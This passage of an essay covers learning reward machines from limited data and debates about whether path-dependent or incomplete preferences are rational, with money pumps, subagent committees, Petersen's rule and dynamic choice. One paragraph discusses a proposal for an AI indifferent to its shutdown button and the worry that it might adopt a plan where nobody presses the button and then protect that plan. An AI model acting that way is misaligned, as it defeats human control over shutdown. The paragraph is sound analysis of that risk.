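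The maze also shows why learning the goal may not be enough. A one-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at the exit reproduces the return exactly, but the agent still has to remember the path, because the path is a hidden fact about the world, like the infection in the doctor's case.

### When several memories fit the data

Suppose a learner has seen only that PSPS scores 3 and PPSS scores 1. One explanation is that the diner counts changes of meal. Another is that the reward depends only on the date and the current meal, with 1 point each for soup on day two, pizza on day three and soup on day four. Both explanations fit the data, but the date-based reward gives SPSP a score of 0, while the diner gives it 3. More scores for the original two menus would not distinguish the explanations. Adding scores for SPSP, PPPP and SSSS would rule out every reward based only on the date and the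 current meal.

In principle, enough variety in the data solves this problem for finite machines. If two machines have at most n states each and give the same rewards on every history of up to 2n − 1 steps, they agree on all histories. The diner's machine has three states, so a learner that knows three states are enough could identify the goal from exact scores for the 62 menus of up to five days. The task with three pairs of coloured balls needs 27 states, which raises the bound to 53 steps. Even with only two possible events per step, there are about nine quadrillion histories of that length.

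A learner can't detect some differences in preferences, however many comparisons it sees. If both runs in every comparison begin with the same promise, the learner can't distinguish Ann from Ben, who differ only over whether to make promises.

Accurate predictions on existing data are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right goal. On the lunar lander task, Early and colleagues' score-only design predicted scores slightly better than the third design, but only agents trained with the third design reliably learned to hover. Good behaviour isn't conclusive evidence either. When all the sensors in Parac and colleagues' coffee task were noisy, agents did better with a learned machine than with the correct one because the learned machine was less likely to end a run by mistake.

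Training can make the problem worse, since an improving agent visits different histories from those in the original data. It may also stop visiting informative ones. Parac and colleagues point out that a successful agent tends to repeat one route, so its runs no longer show what happens on others. They add artificial examples generated from the current machine, which speeds up learning on a hard task. But these examples can preserve the machine's mistakes as well as its correct parts, and Prob-IRM gives them only a quarter of the usual weight.

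A common response is to prefer the smallest memory that fits the data. This would favour remembering yesterday's meal over the whole menu. However, the smallest memory that fits a limited sample may leave out something important. When Parac and colleagues set the penalties for unexplained examples too low, the program chose machines that were too simple to solve the task reliably. A learner could instead look for histories on which the remaining candidates disagree and ask the person about them. In the diner example, one question about SPSP would be enough to reject the clock.

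## Whether path-dependent choice is rational

A program that learns goals from people's choices may copy their mistakes along with their values. One puzzling case is a person who, given a mug and a pen, seems to prefer whichever they already hold. For many philosophers and economists, the usual test of whether preferences are irrational is whether someone could exploit them to drain a person's money.

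### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor with three possible contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays much more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

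A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape by stopping at C. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that also works on people who look ahead. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the professor refuses that too, C. At the last step the professor would swap A for C, so one step earlier they would take B rather than end up with C. The first choice is then between B and A minus $20, and the professor pays because they prefer A minus $20.

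The dean can't exploit the mug owner, because the owner refuses the first swap. If the owner instead always wanted the object they didn't have, somebody could charge them a cent for every swap, forever. Paying would be a mistake only if the owner got nothing for the money. The diner who likes variety would also pay to change meals every day, but the diner gets something for the money, because they prefer a history with more changes.

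One can describe the mug owner's preferences as incomplete, because the owner would refuse to swap even for an extra cent, which an indifferent person would accept. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people hold on to what they own, stick with the status quo and let sunk costs influence their choices.

### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) builds a general theory on such refusals. Its example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. If it has one of the two toppings, it won't trade it for the other. It behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap.

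Wentworth claims that a committee like this can represent any consistent path-dependent preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent is always in some state, and moves to another only if it prefers the new one.
2. If it has no preference between two states, it stays where it is.
3. Its preferences contain no cycles, since otherwise somebody could pump it. This is what "consistent" means here.
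4. If a preference depends on how the agent reached a state, one can split that state by route. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. "New York" then becomes two states.
5. For finitely many states without cycles, there are finitely many rankings such that the agent prefers y to x exactly when every ranking puts y above x. Each ranking is the utility function of one committee member.

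The last step is a theorem, but it assumes that preferences are transitive. An agent might move from x to y and from y to z, yet refuse to move directly from x to z. Its preferences contain no cycle, but any committee that approved the two short moves would also approve the long one. Wentworth avoids this problem by counting every chain of acceptable moves as a preference.

A diner might always prefer a topping they haven't tried and never want to go back to an old one. The state must then include the current topping and the set of toppings tried. With n toppings, the current one can be any of n, and the diner may or may not have tried each of the others, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. That is 12 for three toppings and about 10.5 million for 20. Every swap adds a topping to the set, so there are no cycles.

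Although the number of states grows quickly, two committee members are enough to predict the diner's answer to every possible offer. Both care most about how many toppings the diner has tried. When two states tie on that count, one member prefers toppings early in the alphabet and the other prefers late ones. So both approve any new topping, and one of them vetoes any return to an old one.

Wentworth's claim therefore passes the test, but the committee doesn't explain much. The diner doesn't care about the alphabet, which is there only to produce vetoes. A single utility function, the number of toppings tried, already accounts for every swap the diner makes. This function fails only if the diner would also refuse a small bribe to go back to an old topping. The path dependence is in the memory that step 4 added to the state.

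### Agreeing not to veto

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by agreeing in advance to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and must both approve any swap. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

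Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they will start with or what the offer will be, each can promise not to use his veto. The table gives their expected utilities.

| Agreement | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Only John gives way | 2.75 | 1.50 |
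| Only David gives way | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Both give way | 2.50 | 2.00 |

If both give way, the chance of anchovy stays at 50 percent, but the 25 percent chance of mushroom becomes an extra 25 percent chance of pepperoni. Both men gain, and together they now act on one complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

The bargain may need some randomness. If three offers in four were pepperoni, David would lose his anchovy too often and be better off without the bargain. They can fix this by having David give way with probability one third, which again keeps the chance of anchovy at 50 percent.

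Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Without such a trio, a single utility function fits the agent, provided the agent may refuse swaps between options that tie. Wentworth's original pizza agent has no such trio, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only toppings it can't rank against each other. The mug owner has one if they would refuse to trade the mug even for a pen and a dollar, because the pen with the dollar is better than the pen alone, but they can't rank either against the mug.

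The argument has weaknesses, several of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. John and David plan ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future whenever they trade. This would make sense if a designer or evolution had set their preferences beforehand, but it is odd for two people who make the agreement themselves. The argument also requires that they expect the same offers and that the agreement binds them, since each will later want to use the veto he gave up.

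### Remembering what one gave up

Suppose someone who can't rank a mug against a pen has a mug and a dollar. They swap both for a pen, then swap the pen for the mug. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences, as long as it remembers its earlier options.

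Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, lets an agent follow any plan that its present preferences allow, unless a plan available earlier was strictly better. The person holding the pen must therefore refuse the mug, because they could have kept the mug and the dollar. Someone who had been given the pen could accept the same offer. The rule thus produces a history-dependent policy even if the agent's preferences don't concern the past.

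The rule also prevents missed gains. If the second offer were the mug and $2 for the pen, a person who refused every swap between mugs and pens would end up with the mug and $1. Petersen's rule excludes this, because the person could have had the mug and $2. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that Wentworth and Lorell's agents do badly because they look only one step ahead and leave the status quo only for something they prefer.

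In the table for John and David, keeping both vetoes is worse for both men than giving both up, so the rule excludes it. The rule allows the other three agreements, including those in which one man gets his own ranking. Avoiding a sure loss therefore doesn't require the pair to adopt any particular complete ranking.

Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the rule just makes the agent complete them at the start. Petersen answered that the other plans were equally permissible and that the agent might choose differently next time. Someone indifferent between a mug and a pen would certainly take a pen and a dollar over the mug, whereas someone who can't rank the mug and the pen might still take the mug.

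Petersen's answer is enough if the question is whether incomplete preferences must make an agent worse off. It is less reassuring for the application they had in mind, Elliott Thornley's proposal for an AI system with no preference about whether people press its shutdown button. Wentworth worried that the system might adopt a plan in which nobody presses the button and then protect that plan. Petersen agreed that the rule alone would not prevent this, and relied on the proposal's other conditions to prevent it.

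Gustafsson rejects the use of memory itself. For the person holding the pen, the lost dollar is a sunk cost. The principle behind this, *decision-tree separability*, requires that the rationality of a choice depend only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. With this principle, Gustafsson constructs a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose the person has a mug and $2, and a dollar or two never settles whether the mug is better than the pen. They face these offers, and accepting any of the first three ends the matter:

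1. Take the mug and $1.
2. Otherwise, take the mug alone.
3. Otherwise, take the pen and $1.
4. Otherwise, choose between the mug with $2 and the pen alone.

At step 4, the person might choose the pen alone. A cautious person avoids that risk by taking the pen and $1 at step 3. At step 2, they might therefore take the mug alone or go on to get the pen and $1. To avoid ending up with the mug alone, they take the mug and $1 at step 1. They have paid a dollar that they could have kept by refusing the first three offers and choosing the mug at the end.

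This argument fails at step 4 if the agent has memory. A person who has just turned down the pen and $1 has a reason not to take the pen alone, so they can safely refuse the earlier offers. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

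| Argument | What the agent foresees | What the decision tree is like |
|---|---|---|
| Standard money pump | Nothing beyond the present trade | An exploiter chooses the order of trades |
| Committee with vetoes | Nothing beyond the present offer | Offers to leave the current state, without chance events |
| Agreement between John and David | The likely offers when they agree, nothing when they trade | Random offers after a binding agreement |
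| Gustafsson's four offers | The whole tree and its own later choices | Only branches still ahead matter |
| Petersen's rule | All the branches it knows about | Earlier branches matter too |

Petersen also considers branches the agent had not foreseen. New options can then force it to choose one option over another even though it can't rank the two, but at least one choice always stays open for each group of options that it can rank against one another.

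### Should only the future matter?

Separability has a longer history in decision theory. In 1988 Peter Hammond defended *consequentialism*, which here means that a choice should depend only on the outcomes still ahead. Bowling and colleagues' principle of sequential consistency is similar. An agent that accepts consequentialism and sticks to its plans must satisfy the independence axiom.

Mark Machina replied in 1989 that risks an agent has already borne can matter. In his example, a mother with one treat tosses a coin to choose fairly between her son and daughter, and her daughter wins. If the mother considered only the future, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Instead, she gives her daughter the treat because her son has had his chance.

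Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice* in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would otherwise prefer to deviate. In *sophisticated choice*, an older idea of Robert Strotz's, the agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will follow. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best without considering whether it will follow through.

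Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives an example in which these approaches disagree, told here with prizes in dollars. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Before somebody draws a ball, a player chooses between two options:

- *Safe* pays $45 if the ball is amber or blue, and $90 if it is green.
- *Bet* also pays $90 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the player learns this and then bets on amber or blue, winning $90 if right and nothing if wrong.

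The player is cautious about the unknown proportions and values each plan at the lowest expected payoff those proportions allow. Planning to bet on blue is worth $60, because blue and green balls both win and together they always number 60. Safe is worth $45 and planning to bet on amber is worth $30, their expected payoffs if no ball is green.

Suppose the player has chosen Bet and learns that the ball isn't green. There may be no blue balls, so a bet on blue is now worth $0. Even if all 60 unknown balls are blue, amber still has a one-in-three chance, so a bet on amber is worth $30, and the player's preference has reversed.

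| Approach | First choice | If the ball isn't green | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Bet | Switches to amber | $30 |
| Sophisticated | Safe | No further choice | $45 |
| Resolute | Bet | Keeps to blue | $60 |
| Machina's | Bet | Still wants blue | $60 |

Hammond would blame the player's preferences instead. A player who assumed 40 blue balls and 20 green ones would have no conflict, since blue would be the better bet both before and after the news.

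McClennen's and Machina's players make the same bets for different reasons. McClennen's resolute player bets on blue only because of the plan. Machina's player still wants to bet on blue, because they have borne the risk that the ball would be green and they judge the bet as part of the whole gamble. Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is that it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered, at the time. This objection applies to McClennen's player but not to Machina's.

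Gustafsson also replies to Machina that earlier choices may affect the value of present options, but that options the agent passed up do not. This reply answers Petersen more directly than it answers Machina, since the prize for green was a possible result of chance, like the son's winning the treat, and not an option the player turned down.

The $60 is the resolute plan's value at the start, so it doesn't show that resolve is rational. If the ball turns out not to be green, the resolute player turns down a bet worth $30 by their own cautious standard for one worth $0. The sophisticated player never does this, but gives up $15 at the start because they can't rely on their later self. As Siniscalchi notes, such a player may even refuse free information if refusing also limits their later options.

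Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that standard requirements such as transitivity and independence bind only agents who want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time and between situations. This fits the urn example well, because someone who doesn't mind valuing bets differently before and after the news has made no obvious mistake, although they should expect to end up worse off.

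### What each view permits

None of this counts against an agent that maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility over complete histories, because such an agent is dynamically consistent however much its utility depends on the past. Suppose its plan is best at the start, but a better continuation exists after some history the plan might lead to. Including that continuation would have made the whole plan better at the start, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was best.

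Ignoring the past can break this consistency. On Monday, the variety-loving diner plans PSPS, which has three changes of meal. On Tuesday, a diner who disregards Monday's pizza sees PSP and SPS as equally good for the remaining days, because each has two changes. Choosing PSP would result in PPSP, which has only two changes.

Hammond's view permits the diner's goal if each outcome still ahead is described as a complete history that includes the earlier meals. Gustafsson also allows such descriptions, but only if the differences they record are rational to care about. A meal or a promise could qualify, but the mere fact that one could have kept a dollar does not. Machina would also include past risks that never materialized, and McClennen would include the plans one has adopted. The mug owner can meet even Gustafsson's condition if they simply dislike swapping, because a swap is an actual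 event.

Changing tastes are harder to accommodate. A student who expects to love opera later, but now wants any leftover money spent on football, can't satisfy both preferences. A naive student saves the money and later spends it on opera. A sophisticated student buys football tickets now, if they are available that far ahead. A resolute student saves the money and later spends it on football, despite preferring opera by then.
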